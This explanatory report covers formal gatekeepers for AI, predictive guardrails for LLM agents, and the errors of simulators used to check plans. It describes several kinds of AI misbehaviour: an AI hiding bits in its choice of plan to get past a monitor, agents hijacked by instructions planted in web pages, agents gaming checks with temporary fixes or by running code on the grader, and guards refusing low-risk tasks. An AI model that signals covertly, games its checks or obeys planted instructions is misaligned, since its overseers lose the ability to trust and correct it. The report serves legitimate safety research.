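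Proofs about a whole grid are much harder, because voltages don't rise and fall in simple proportion to load and the proof has to cover hours of switching. Engineers already use one shortcut, the Lyapunov function, which gives every state of a system a number, somewhat like its energy. If they can show that the number always falls, they know the system will settle down, without tracing every path it might take. In Dalrymple's design, an AI model searches for the proof and a small, trusted program checks it, because a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. Even the planner could write the proof, because the program would reject a false one.

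This removes one way for a planner to cheat, since nobody has to pick scenarios. The planner still must not control the world model or the specification, because a proof about the wrong model doesn't show what the plan would do in reality. Dalrymple wanted AI models to help write both in a language people could read, and teams of people to audit the result.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, the programme's current director, describes how short proofs could be enough, without anyone having to prove a plan safe for months ahead. An advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, trusted one stands by. The verifier tries to prove that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety over the next couple of steps. If the verifier can't prove this, the simple controller takes over. On the grid, an AI could keep West disconnected only as long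 as the operator's ordinary procedures could still recover from what came next. A separate monitor would also switch control to the simple controller if measurements diverged from the model's predictions.

### Can the world model be good enough?

Critics mostly doubt the world model. Dickson cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had used formal verification to rule out bugs in the landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the gatekeeper design only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time studying the threats directly.

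Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model but replies that a model can be correct without being exact. In the grid example, the model uses a range for demand rather than an exact prediction, and the proof holds as long as demand stays inside that range. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can really happen, along with some things that can't.

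It is still unclear how complicated a system can become before that range is too wide to be useful. Dickson argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, scientists would have to simulate a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading project simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. Ammann replies that a much narrower check would be enough. It would compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, to rule out any combination that could let the virus in. That check would also block some helpful gene therapies, just as the grid gatekeeper would block plans that were probably fine.

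One critic, who had been offered co-authorship of the position paper, commented under Ammann's post that it was "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations were feasible, and asked for a demonstration. The critic also argued that if there were a guarantee, nobody would need a monitor. That is a good reason to avoid the word "guarantee", but a weaker objection to the design, because the proof depends on the model being right and the monitor checks whether it is.

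The dispute is partly about how much the advocates promise. Dickson took them to be promising that AI systems in the physical world would never fail. Martinez Suñe, a researcher now at ARIA, replied that the specification can allow a stated probability of harm. Ammann also limits the claim to fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. She excludes chatbots and most problems that depend on what individual people decide. The power grid is a strong candidate because its equations are well established and its operators have long records of how wrong their demand forecasts were.

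Even with a perfect world model, someone still has to write the specification. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that there are fundamental limits on how far anyone can specify correct behaviour. Ammann proposes specifying less, by giving the gatekeeper a list of states that the system must avoid instead of a definition of everything people value. Anyone can inspect the list. This works for voltages, which engineers already limit, but it wouldn't protect a hospital that nobody had thought to include.

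An AI might also hide a message in its choice between acceptable plans. If 1,024 switching plans would all pass, its choice of one can carry ten bits. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The AI could then either give that answer or decline, which conveys one bit at most. Few grid problems have a single acceptable answer, so the reviewer would first have to add rules that exclude all but one.

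### How ARIA changed course

In the thesis, Dalrymple aimed to provide the kind of demonstration the critic asked for, by showing AI outperforming existing methods in at least one field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. The first example was balancing electricity grids. SAGEflex, an ARIA-funded project, deals with AI that coordinates millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), a lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting this kind of AI. The SAGEflex team set out to write safety specifications and build a series of test problems.

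ARIA had also set aside £18 million for a single team to develop the machine learning that a gatekeeper would need. Dalrymple stopped the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), he said that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought they would soon gain many of the necessary skills anyway.

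Ammann later took over as director and published a second version of the thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moves the £18 million to tools for writing models, storing and checking proofs, and helping people audit them. The original programme had hoped to build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely and puts more weight on making society resilient. A gatekeeper also can't restrain an AI that people are free to run without one, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page says rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

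Cybersecurity became the first application. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. It has cancelled a planned second funding round for physical systems, though existing projects in that area will run to their scheduled end. ARIA says cybersecurity is more urgent and produces results faster. The critics' main objection is also weakest there, because a program is already written in a formal language and a proof can refer to the code itself. In HACMS, an earlier American military programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

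The possible later uses listed in Ammann's thesis still include grid modelling and deciding which power stations should run. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

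## Do simulation checks make AI agents safer in experiments?

A gatekeeper that requires proofs needs a world model precise enough to support them, and nobody has such a model for an AI agent that reads email, edits files or operates a phone. For these agents, researchers have built a less strict version called a predictive guardrail. Before the agent's next action takes effect, a second program predicts the consequences and checks them against a list of safety rules. If the predicted consequences break a rule, the guardrail blocks the action or asks the agent for a different one.

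The agents in these experiments are adaptive, so the guardrail checks individual steps while the work is under way. Older, reactive guardrails judge only whether an action looks dangerous now. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what this misses, in which an agent setting up a coding project changes the computer's main version of Python to get the code running. The change looks like a harmless upgrade, but other parts of the system depend on the old version, and the owner may have to reinstall the operating system.

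### What the makers of guardrails found

SafePred uses a language model as its predictor. For each proposed action, the model receives a description of the screen, the user's task, the safety rules and the last few steps. It forecasts the next screen and the action's effect on the rest of the task, then lists the rules the action would break. A formula turns that list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent gets the forecast as feedback and tries again.

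Chen and colleagues tested simulation checks with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, the agent followed the rules in 99% of tasks, up from 87% without a guardrail. On WASP, where web pages contain planted instructions meant to hijack the agent, that rate rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more tasks on both.

Foresight accounts for only part of this. A reactive guardrail that also ran on Qwen3-Max reached 93% on both tests, so prediction added five or six points. On the OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, where foresight should matter most, the unguarded agent already complied 93.2% of the time. SafePred and a general instruction to be safe each raised that to 100%, but the agent given the instruction completed only 2.3% of those tasks.

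For phones, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, trained a small model to look at a screen and a proposed tap, describe in words what would happen next, and label the result safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the task. They tested it on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks and combined the two kinds of mistake in one score, where lower is better:

risk cost = α × H + (1 − α) × L

Here *H* is the share of high-risk tasks that the agent carried out, and *L* is the share of low-risk tasks that it refused. With α at 0.8, the guardrail cut the score from 0.301 to 0.145 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.368 to 0.180 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yu and colleagues also report the scores with α at 0.5, so *H* and *L* can be calculated. For GPT-5.1, *H* fell from about 37% to 13%, while *L* rose from 1% to 22%. For Gemini, *H* fell from 46% to 16%, and *L* rose from zero to 26%. The guardrail therefore stopped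 about two-thirds of the high-risk tasks that the agents would otherwise have carried out, but the agents refused roughly a fifth to a quarter of the low-risk ones. On yes-or-no questions about the next screen, the guardrail's forecasting model was right 76% of the time, compared with 83% for people.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster guardrail, a small neural network that keeps a running numerical summary of what the agent has done. It predicts how a proposed action would change that summary, then estimates whether the action is itself harmful and whether the sequence is heading towards harm. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with more than seven seconds for SafePred. On held-out tasks from the collection that supplied its training data, DreamGuard stepped in before the first harmful action in 96% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 4% of safe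 ones. On three other collections, it caught about three-quarters of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 10% to 29% of safe ones.

Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on these four collections, and it caught between 15% and 38% of the unsafe runs. Chen and colleagues used a different measure, how often a guarded agent kept to the rules, and researchers tend to tune a rival's system less carefully than their own. Even so, the gap between the two sets of results is wide enough that a reviewer shouldn't expect a guardrail to do as well on new tasks as it did in its developers' tests.

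### Four agents and three settings

The most informative experiment comes from a group that wasn't promoting its own guardrail. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested GPT-5.6-Terra, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemini-3.7-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash as agents, each in two environments. HarnessAudit consists of office-style workflows with rules about which tools, files and information the agent may use. IS-Bench consists of simulated household chores, such as cleaning an electric fan.

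The agent ran in three settings. In the first, it had no predictor. In the second, it could ask a predictor about an action and was free to ignore the answer. In the third, a guardrail checked the agent's actions before they took effect and blocked any that looked too risky. After a block, the agent had to propose another action, which the guardrail also checked.

The table gives the results for two of the agents. The office columns are scores out of 100, with partial credit. The household columns give the percentage of runs that completed the task and the percentage that also passed every safety check.

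| Agent | Predictor | Office: safety | Office: completion | Household: completed safely | Household: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 76.8 | 83.6 | 23.0 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Optional | 73.4 | 84.4 | 24.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Can block | 85.1 | 82.4 | 22.4 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | None | 72.5 | 89.8 | 27.5 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Optional | 75.1 | 83.3 | 22.0 | 95.0 |
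| GPT-5.6-Terra | Can block | 78.3 | 85.2 | 26.0 | 94.0 |

On the office tasks, blocking made all four agents safer, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Three completed less, including GLM, which gained the most safety but lost 8.4 points of completion. On the household tasks, blocking helped only Gemini, whose share of safely completed runs rose from 20% to 33%. The other three did worse than with no predictor, though not all by a clear margin.

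Letting agents choose whether to consult a predictor did little to make them safer. Qwen consulted it in 47% of office tasks and GPT-5.6-Terra in 25%. After a consultation, the agents changed their next action about nine times in ten, but their recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one was at most 20%, and zero for GPT-5.6-Terra.

On the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor when it was optional, yet its share of safely completed runs was 5.5 points lower than with no predictor. Forecasts can't have caused this drop, so it was due either to chance or to a change in the model's behaviour when its instructions mentioned the tool. Differences of a few points in the household results are therefore weak evidence of the predictor's effect.

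Blocking also used many more tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write and that users usually pay for. With a guardrail that could block actions, an office task took about 850,000 tokens on average, 6.3 times as many as without one. A household task took 3.2 times as many. Each check sends the history and the rules to the predictor again, and each blocked action leads to another proposal and another check.

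### Why did forecasts help so unevenly?

One reason is that many of the forecasts were poor. Zhao and colleagues gave seven models recorded runs, cut off partway, and asked whether a later action would break a rule. The models often got a good overall score while missing many of the dangerous actions. For example, if 50 actions in 1,000 are dangerous and a model flags 20 of those and nothing else, it is right 97% of the time but misses 60% of the dangerous actions.

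Several models missed many more risks when they had to look beyond the next action. To forecast the fourth action from now, the predictor has to guess both what the agent will do in between and how the environment will respond. A reviewer with a fixed plan already has the list of actions, so it only has to predict how the environment will respond.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the agents used the content of the forecasts. They altered the forecasts in five ways and gave them to the guarded agents on the office tasks. Four of the changes damaged only the text the agent could read, by deleting the explanation, garbling its key words, or replacing it with filler or irrelevant text. The guardrail still had the original verdict on whether the action was risky.

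When irrelevant text replaced the explanation, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM's scores moved in the same directions. Zhao and colleagues take such results as evidence that agents don't base their decisions on the content of a forecast. But the guardrail still blocked the same kinds of action, so for these two agents the block probably provided most of the safety, and the explanation helped them find a permitted way to finish. Gemini did worse on both scores without a proper explanation, so the explanation must have helped it.

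The fifth change reversed the forecasts, so the guardrail blocked actions it had predicted to be safe and allowed those it had predicted to be risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 and Gemini's to a perfect 100, while their completion scores fell to 13.7 and 4.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score means little without the completion score.

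In one household run, the guardrail correctly blocked a dangerous action but allowed it on the second attempt, although the danger had not changed. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and suggested switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, under the blocking threshold of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring would make the hazard manageable. The guardrail let the action through, and the run failed both its safety check and its task. A pass rule fixed in advance, such as "no pouring next to a live socket", would have blocked both proposals.

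### Was the predictor independent?

In the main experiment, the same model was both the agent and the predictor. The guardrail prompted it with the proposed action and the rules to predict what would happen. This is close to asking the planner, except that the guardrail did it every time, in a separate request, and could act on the answer. Such a check is weak, as the experiments on self-critique would suggest, but it was still better than none on the office tasks.

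Zhao and colleagues also kept Qwen as the agent and changed the source of the forecast. One version used a sandbox instead of a prediction. It ran the proposed action in a copy of the environment's current state and checked the actual result against the safety rules. The table compares scores on the office tasks when the guardrail could block actions.

| Source of the forecast | Safety without guardrail | Safety with guardrail | Completion with guardrail |
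|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (same model) | 76.8 | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 78.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.4 | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| Sandbox run | 76.8 | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Checking Qwen's plans with Qwen itself improved safety by 8.3 points, while checking them with other models improved it by 2.7 and 3.7 points. The first column gives a sense of the noise, since its results vary by two points even though they all come from the same agent with no predictor. The gap between same-model and other-model checking is larger than that, but not by enough to prove that a model is its own best checker. Still, it counts against the idea that independence is enough, and that a reviewer can get a good check just by asking a different model. Another language model may not share the agent's blind spots, but it works from the same description of the situation and may understand the task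 no better.

*SeerGuard* reports a related comparison, in which the agent carried out 43% of high-risk tasks with no guard. When an untrained copy of the agent's own model acted as the guard, the agent carried out 14% of high-risk tasks and refused 29% of low-risk ones. With a guard specially trained from that same model, it carried out 13% of high-risk tasks and refused 17% of low-risk ones. Here the training mostly reduced needless refusals.

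Sandbox runs helped only one of the three agents, which is more surprising because a sandbox shows what actions really do instead of predicting it. Qwen's safety score with the sandbox was 84.7, no better than with its own predictions, and its completion was lower. GLM's safety score was about the same either way. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with its own predictions to 82.4 with the sandbox, and it completed slightly more, though it still broke rules.

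The sandbox ran only one action at a time. In the heat-wave example, such a check would simulate disconnecting West at 14:00, find every line within its limits and approve the action. The problem appears only if the simulation continues to 17:00 and North fails. A single-step check also can't prevent the agent from misusing a safe result later. These scores are therefore evidence about step-by-step checking, and independently simulating a complete plan could do better or worse.

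None of these studies tested the main reason for wanting independence, which is that a planner may benefit from a reassuring forecast. Chen and colleagues designed SafePred for agents that are not malicious, though outsiders may try to hijack them. Zhao and colleagues likewise gave their models no incentive to bias their predictions. If developers had rewarded a model for getting its actions approved, its forecasts might be much less useful than Qwen's were here, while a sandbox would still give the same result.

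### Agents with a perfect simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact copy of the environment to use as a simulator, so poor forecasts can't explain the results. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole, pushing boxes onto targets, finding a way through rooms, and moving objects with a robot arm. At each turn, the agent could either act for real or try an action in the copy and see exactly what would happen.

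With the simulator available, six of the nine models succeeded less often on average. One showed no change, GPT-5 improved by one percentage point, and GPT-5-mini improved by two. There were a few real gains on individual tasks, such as GPT-5 crossing the lake in 89% of attempts, up from 77%.

Five of the nine agents used the simulator in fewer than 30% of tasks, and GPT-5 used it in about 20%. But using it more did not necessarily help. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%, the largest drop of any agent. Agents that called the simulator many times in one task tended to fail, probably in part because they turned to it when they were already struggling. When Qian and colleagues required a simulation before every real action, average performance fell on all four kinds of task.

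Since the forecasts were accurate, the failures must have come from how the agents used them. Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify the failures and found that agents often got stuck in loops, or planned again after each simulation without making progress. Some misread the simulation results. The rules of the experiment may also have contributed, because each simulation used up one of the agent's limited turns.

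The nine models, none of them Claude or Gemini, came from the generations between GPT-4o and GPT-5, so they are well behind those of late 2026. But the tendency not to simulate also appears in at least one newer model. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor about a household task.

In this experiment, the agent decided when to simulate, which action to try and what the outcome meant, and it often made those decisions badly. In an independent simulation, the reviewer makes them. Giving the planner a better simulator and trusting it to find its own mistakes is a different method, and it mostly failed for these models.

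### People and whole plans

In all these experiments, software or the agent itself read the forecast, and no human reviewer used simulation results to decide whether a plan should go ahead. The nearest evidence is *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people approve an agent's actions. In one of its examples, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, some steps later, asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

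Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt accepted 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw a full log of the agent's earlier steps and the user's original instructions accepted 32.5%. A third version presented the same facts as the log plus a sentence stating the combined consequence, and its acceptance rate was 24.2%. After statistical adjustment, this rate was 7.9 points lower than with the log alone, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

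The consequence statements in this study came from a trusted record of events, not from the agent's account or a simulation, and they were always correct. A simulator would sometimes be wrong, and people might trust it anyway. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. Its participants found errors faster and felt more confident when they used a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

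Checking a whole plan before the agent starts is also largely untested in these experiments. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes systems that check the full plan in advance from those that check each action as the agent chooses it. A step-by-step check cannot examine actions the agent has not yet chosen.

A laboratory system from Google comes closest to checking a plan in advance. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, describe a digital twin of a robotic workstation that handles liquids. An AI agent writes the commands in blocks, each covering one stage of an experiment, and every block must pass a virtual run before the robot moves. In one case, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The twin rejected the move because the tips needed at least 72.0 millimetres and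 the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The agent then switched to seven tips.

In another case, a series of dilutions went wrong on the real robot even though the commands had passed the virtual run. Each step should have halved the concentration of a dye, but much of the dye stayed at the bottom of the wells, and the robot carried too much of it forward. The twin tracked volumes and positions but not how well liquids mix. A human operator found the cause by watching the video. Delley and colleagues had no comparison group for these case studies, so their results don't show how many of the errors the agent would have caught if someone had asked it to check.

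## Where do simulators go wrong, and can a plan exploit their errors?

Google's laboratory twin did not predict the failed dilutions because it had no model of mixing. Every simulator's predictions differ from what happens in the world, and engineers call this difference the *fidelity gap*. A reviewer needs to know how big the gap is for the outcome in question, and whether the planner could have produced a plan that looks good only because of it.

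### Five sources of error

A simulator with perfect equations still gives wrong answers if it starts from wrong data. On 14 August 2003, MISO, which oversaw the grid in much of the American Midwest, relied on a program that works out the grid's current state from measurements. The program's data showed a line in Indiana as connected when it was out of service, so its results didn't match the measurements. An analyst fixed the entry but forgot to switch the program back to automatic, and by the time somebody noticed, the data was also missing the outage of a second line. The US–Canada task force that investigated found that MISO's tools were working properly again only about two minutes before the start of the cascading failures that cut power to about 50 million people.

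A simulator's parameters, the numbers built into it, can also be wrong. In the European blackout of 2006, the first line to trip connected an E.ON Netz substation to an RWE substation, and the equipment at each end had a different current limit. UCTE found that E.ON Netz's dispatchers had not taken RWE's lower limit into account. A simulation that used E.ON Netz's own figure could have shown a current as safe when it was above RWE's limit.

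Sometimes a simulator leaves out a whole mechanism. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which score many designs, keep the best, alter them at random and score them again. In one story, physicists used such an algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each with a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. Real atoms can't do that, but the model didn't rule it out. After the physicists added a rule against it, the algorithm found an arrangement that broke a different law of physics.

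Models of people have a special weakness, because people may change their behaviour once somebody acts on the model. In the 1960s, data from several countries suggested that a government could get lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, but in the 1970s many countries had high levels of both. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such patterns depend on what people expect, and that a new policy changes their expectations. A simpler mistake is to assume people react faster than they do, as Boeing did with 737 MAX pilots.

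Lastly, a model that worked in every case its makers tried may fail in one they didn't. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row contest on an infinitely large board. Lehman and colleagues describe one entry, produced by an evolutionary algorithm, that won many games by opening with a move very far away. The opposing programs enlarged their internal copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. In 2019, Boeing's Starliner capsule had an unexpected and more expensive problem after Boeing had tested its flight software in separate pieces.

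### How do engineers measure the gap?

*The Digital Twin Landscape* (US National Academies, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of check. Verification checks whether the program solves the model's equations correctly. Validation measures how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off each prediction could be and how much each source of error contributes. A program can pass verification but fail validation, as when it solves the DC approximation correctly but can't show a low voltage because the model leaves voltage changes out.

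Suppose the grid operator's engineers built their network model from records up to 2024. To validate it for the heat-wave plan, they could take 40 hot afternoons from 2025, load the state of the grid at noon on each, have the model predict the 17:00 voltage in the southern suburbs, and compare the predictions with the meter readings. They need new afternoons because they adjusted the model to match the old ones, so testing it on those would make it look more accurate than it is. They compare voltages because the plan's approval depends on them, and a model that predicts line loads well can still predict voltages poorly. If the predictions are usually within 0.01 of the readings, a predicted voltage of 0.955 is too close to the limit of 0.95 to pass.

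The engineers also have to state the range of conditions they checked. If demand never rose above 2,850 MW on those 40 afternoons, and West was always connected, the comparison doesn't show how the model performs at 3,000 MW with West out. The National Academies warn that a real system can enter states far from any its engineers considered when they first checked the twin. They add that a twin may need continual validation, because the system, the sensors and the twin itself all change. The full report, *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), lists checking models outside the range of their data as an area that needs more research. This is a problem for a reviewer, because a record heat wave is by definition outside the range of the data.

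Researchers who train robots in simulators face the fidelity gap whenever they move a robot into the real world. They often measure the real robot, including its weight and friction, and adjust the simulator to match. Another common approach is to train the robot in many versions of the simulator with different values, so that it can't rely on any one version. A reviewer can similarly test a plan with the gas plant's start-up time set to eight, ten and fifteen minutes.

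Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, survey the safety of learned simulators, including those for robots and self-driving cars. They argue that average accuracy can't show that a simulator is safe to use. Realistic-looking videos may have the physics wrong, and a model can be right about almost everything except an obstacle hidden from the robot's view. They suggest looking for *decision-critical* errors, those that would change which plan someone chooses or approves. If the model predicts 800 MW on East, an error of 100 MW makes no difference, since East can carry 1,000 MW indefinitely. If it predicts 1,240 MW, an error of 15 MW matters, because the actual flow could exceed the short-term limit of 1,250 MW.

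Wang and colleagues also separate four levels of evidence: whether a simulator's predictions match reality, whether a planner that uses it chooses safe plans, whether the robot then behaves safely, and whether the whole system stays safe over months of use. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. They found few studies that trace a wrong prediction through to its consequences, so the effect of a given inaccuracy on the safety of robots and cars is still largely unknown.

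### How small errors add up

Even a very accurate simulator can be unreliable over a long plan. Researchers measure its error by the *total variation distance* between its probabilities and the true ones, which is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any one event. Suppose that, after a switching step, the simulator gives a 97% chance of normal operation, 2% of an alarm and 1% of a tripped line, while the true chances are 96.5%, 2.2% and 1.3%. The largest difference is in the chance of normal operation, so the distance is 0.5 percentage points.

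Now take a plan with 20 steps, and suppose the simulator is never off by more than 0.5 points on any step, whatever state the grid is in. Adding up the errors gives at most 10 points. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show how to get a slightly lower limit. Imagine the simulated afternoon and the real one running side by side, matched as closely as their probabilities allow. At each step, the two have at most a 0.5% chance of separating, so the chance that they are still together after 20 steps is at least 0.995²⁰. As long as they are together, they agree about whether any harm has happened. The predicted chance of harm can therefore be wrong by at most

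1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 points. If 300 clean runs have put the simulated failure rate below 1%, the real rate could still be more than 10%.

This is a ceiling, and many simulators will do better, because some errors cancel out and others have nothing to do with harm. But a simple omission can reach it. If a real breaker has a 0.5% chance of jamming at each step and the simulator leaves out jamming, the real chance of at least one jam in 20 steps is 9.5% and the simulated chance is zero. Lobel and Parr use a similar example to prove that no lower ceiling would always hold.

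Reducing the ceiling to one point would require an error of at most 0.05 points per step. Few people could show that they had achieved even 0.5. If an event happens about half the time, it takes about 38,000 observations to measure its frequency to within half a point, and no operator has that many observations of switching off a line in comparable heat waves. It is easier to shorten the stretch that the simulator has to predict. If the operator stops after every five steps, loads fresh measurements and simulates the rest again, the operator relies on each forecast for only five steps. At 0.5 points per step, the forecast can be off by at most 2.5 points over that stretch.

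### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The errors described so far affect any plan, including one picked at random. But a planner usually drafts many plans and submits the one with the best score, which adds another error.

Suppose a planner drafts 1,000 equally good plans. A simulator scores each one with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the scores are within one point of the truth. The plan with the largest positive error will get the highest score. On average, that score will be about 3.2 points too high, even though the simulator has no bias towards high scores.

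| Equally good plans scored | Average overstatement of the top score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and argued that decision analysts underappreciated it. The effect weakens when the plans differ in quality, because the best plan then tends to be chosen for its true value. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and at three standard deviations it is 0.07.

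Those figures come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007). Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation they used to calculate it. Although both are experts on errors in analysis, they did not catch it before publication. The wrong numbers fell as the options moved further apart, as theory predicts, so they looked reasonable until a consultant noticed the problem.

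Smith and Winkler propose moving each score towards what was known about such plans beforehand. If the true quality of plans varies about as much as the simulator's error does, the correction should halve the distance between a plan's score and the average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 such plans will appear about 4.6 points better than average but will really be about 2.3 points better. Searching through many plans is therefore still worthwhile, provided that nobody takes the winning score at face value. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer correction of this kind reduced bias more than existing methods in evaluations at Meta, even when some of its assumptions were badly wrong.

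A self-forecast suffers from the same curse if the planner chose its plan by comparing its own forecasts. This is a good argument for independent simulation, because a simulator that wasn't used to choose the plan isn't especially likely to overrate it. The advantage shrinks if the planner receives the simulator's score and can submit another plan. If it submits 20 equally good plans, the best score will be too high by about 1.9 standard deviations of the simulator's error, on average.

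### When a search finds the simulator's mistakes

Correcting for luck works when a simulator's errors are random, but not when the simulator is badly wrong about one unusual kind of plan, because a thorough search tends to find plans of that kind.

In 1997, the software engineer Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The controller had to stop each plane quickly without putting too much force on the plane or the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They braked with a force so large that the number didn't fit in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. Lehman and colleagues describe several cases like this. In another, virtual swimming creatures learned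 to twitch small body parts very fast. The simulator calculated motion in separate time steps, and the errors from such fast movements added up to free energy that drove the creatures through the water at impossible speeds.

Ordinary validation would probably miss such a bug. Suppose one plan in 10,000 triggers it. Engineers who check the simulator on 300 randomly chosen plans have a 97% chance of never seeing it. But if a planner compares 100,000 drafts, at least one will almost certainly trigger the bug, which will give that draft the top score. The planner can exploit the bug just by picking the highest-scoring draft, without knowing about the bug or intending to cheat.

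*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects similar stories from machine learning, most of them several years old. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned world model of the video game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the fireballs from forming. This earned it a high score in the world model, but the trick doesn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber blamed this partly on the agent's access to the model's internal state, as well as the picture a player would see. That is a reason not to let a planner see the internal state of the simulator that will test it.

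OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, described in 2020, repeatedly found flaws in a physics engine that engineers had written by hand. The hiders pushed ramps through the outer wall so that the seekers couldn't use them, and the seekers "surfed" on top of boxes to get into the hiders' shelters. In experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to run outside the area in which they had control, where the game's own program took over and fought well. The researchers saw the scores rise and thought training was going to plan until they looked at what the agents were doing.

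Language-model agents now exploit the automatic checks on their work in similar ways. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only when an agent's commands show that it was pursuing the score without doing the intended work. Language models read every run, and people then checked each reported exploit against the commands and the instructions. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), where agents repair faulty systems, some agents intentionally passed the checks with a temporary recovery instead of a lasting repair. In an earlier version of one task, a set-up flaw let an agent run its own code on the grading machine.

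In the heat wave, an equivalent plan would keep every voltage within limits until the simulation ends at 20:00 by draining a battery that the city needs at 20:15. The simulator's physics would be correct, but the reviewer would have ended the simulation too early.

### How common is it?

Researchers chose these stories because they were surprising, so the stories can't show how often a plan exploits its simulator. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a case where the plan seems not to have done so. Its agent uses a learned model to plan a few steps ahead, acts, and then plans again from the new situation. When the task was to swing up a jointed pendulum, the model's predicted returns were close to the actual ones. The paper attributes this to the short planning horizon and to replanning at every step. This was one fairly simple task, and the paper acknowledges that the models for other tasks may be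 less accurate.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if there are two ways of behaving, A and B, such that A is better in reality but B gets the higher score in the simulator. The paper proves that when an agent can adjust the probabilities of its actions as finely as it likes, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all the options correctly or gives them all the same score. This rules out a simulator that scores some unequal options as equal but ranks the rest correctly. The same result holds if the agent considers only options that are nearly the best.

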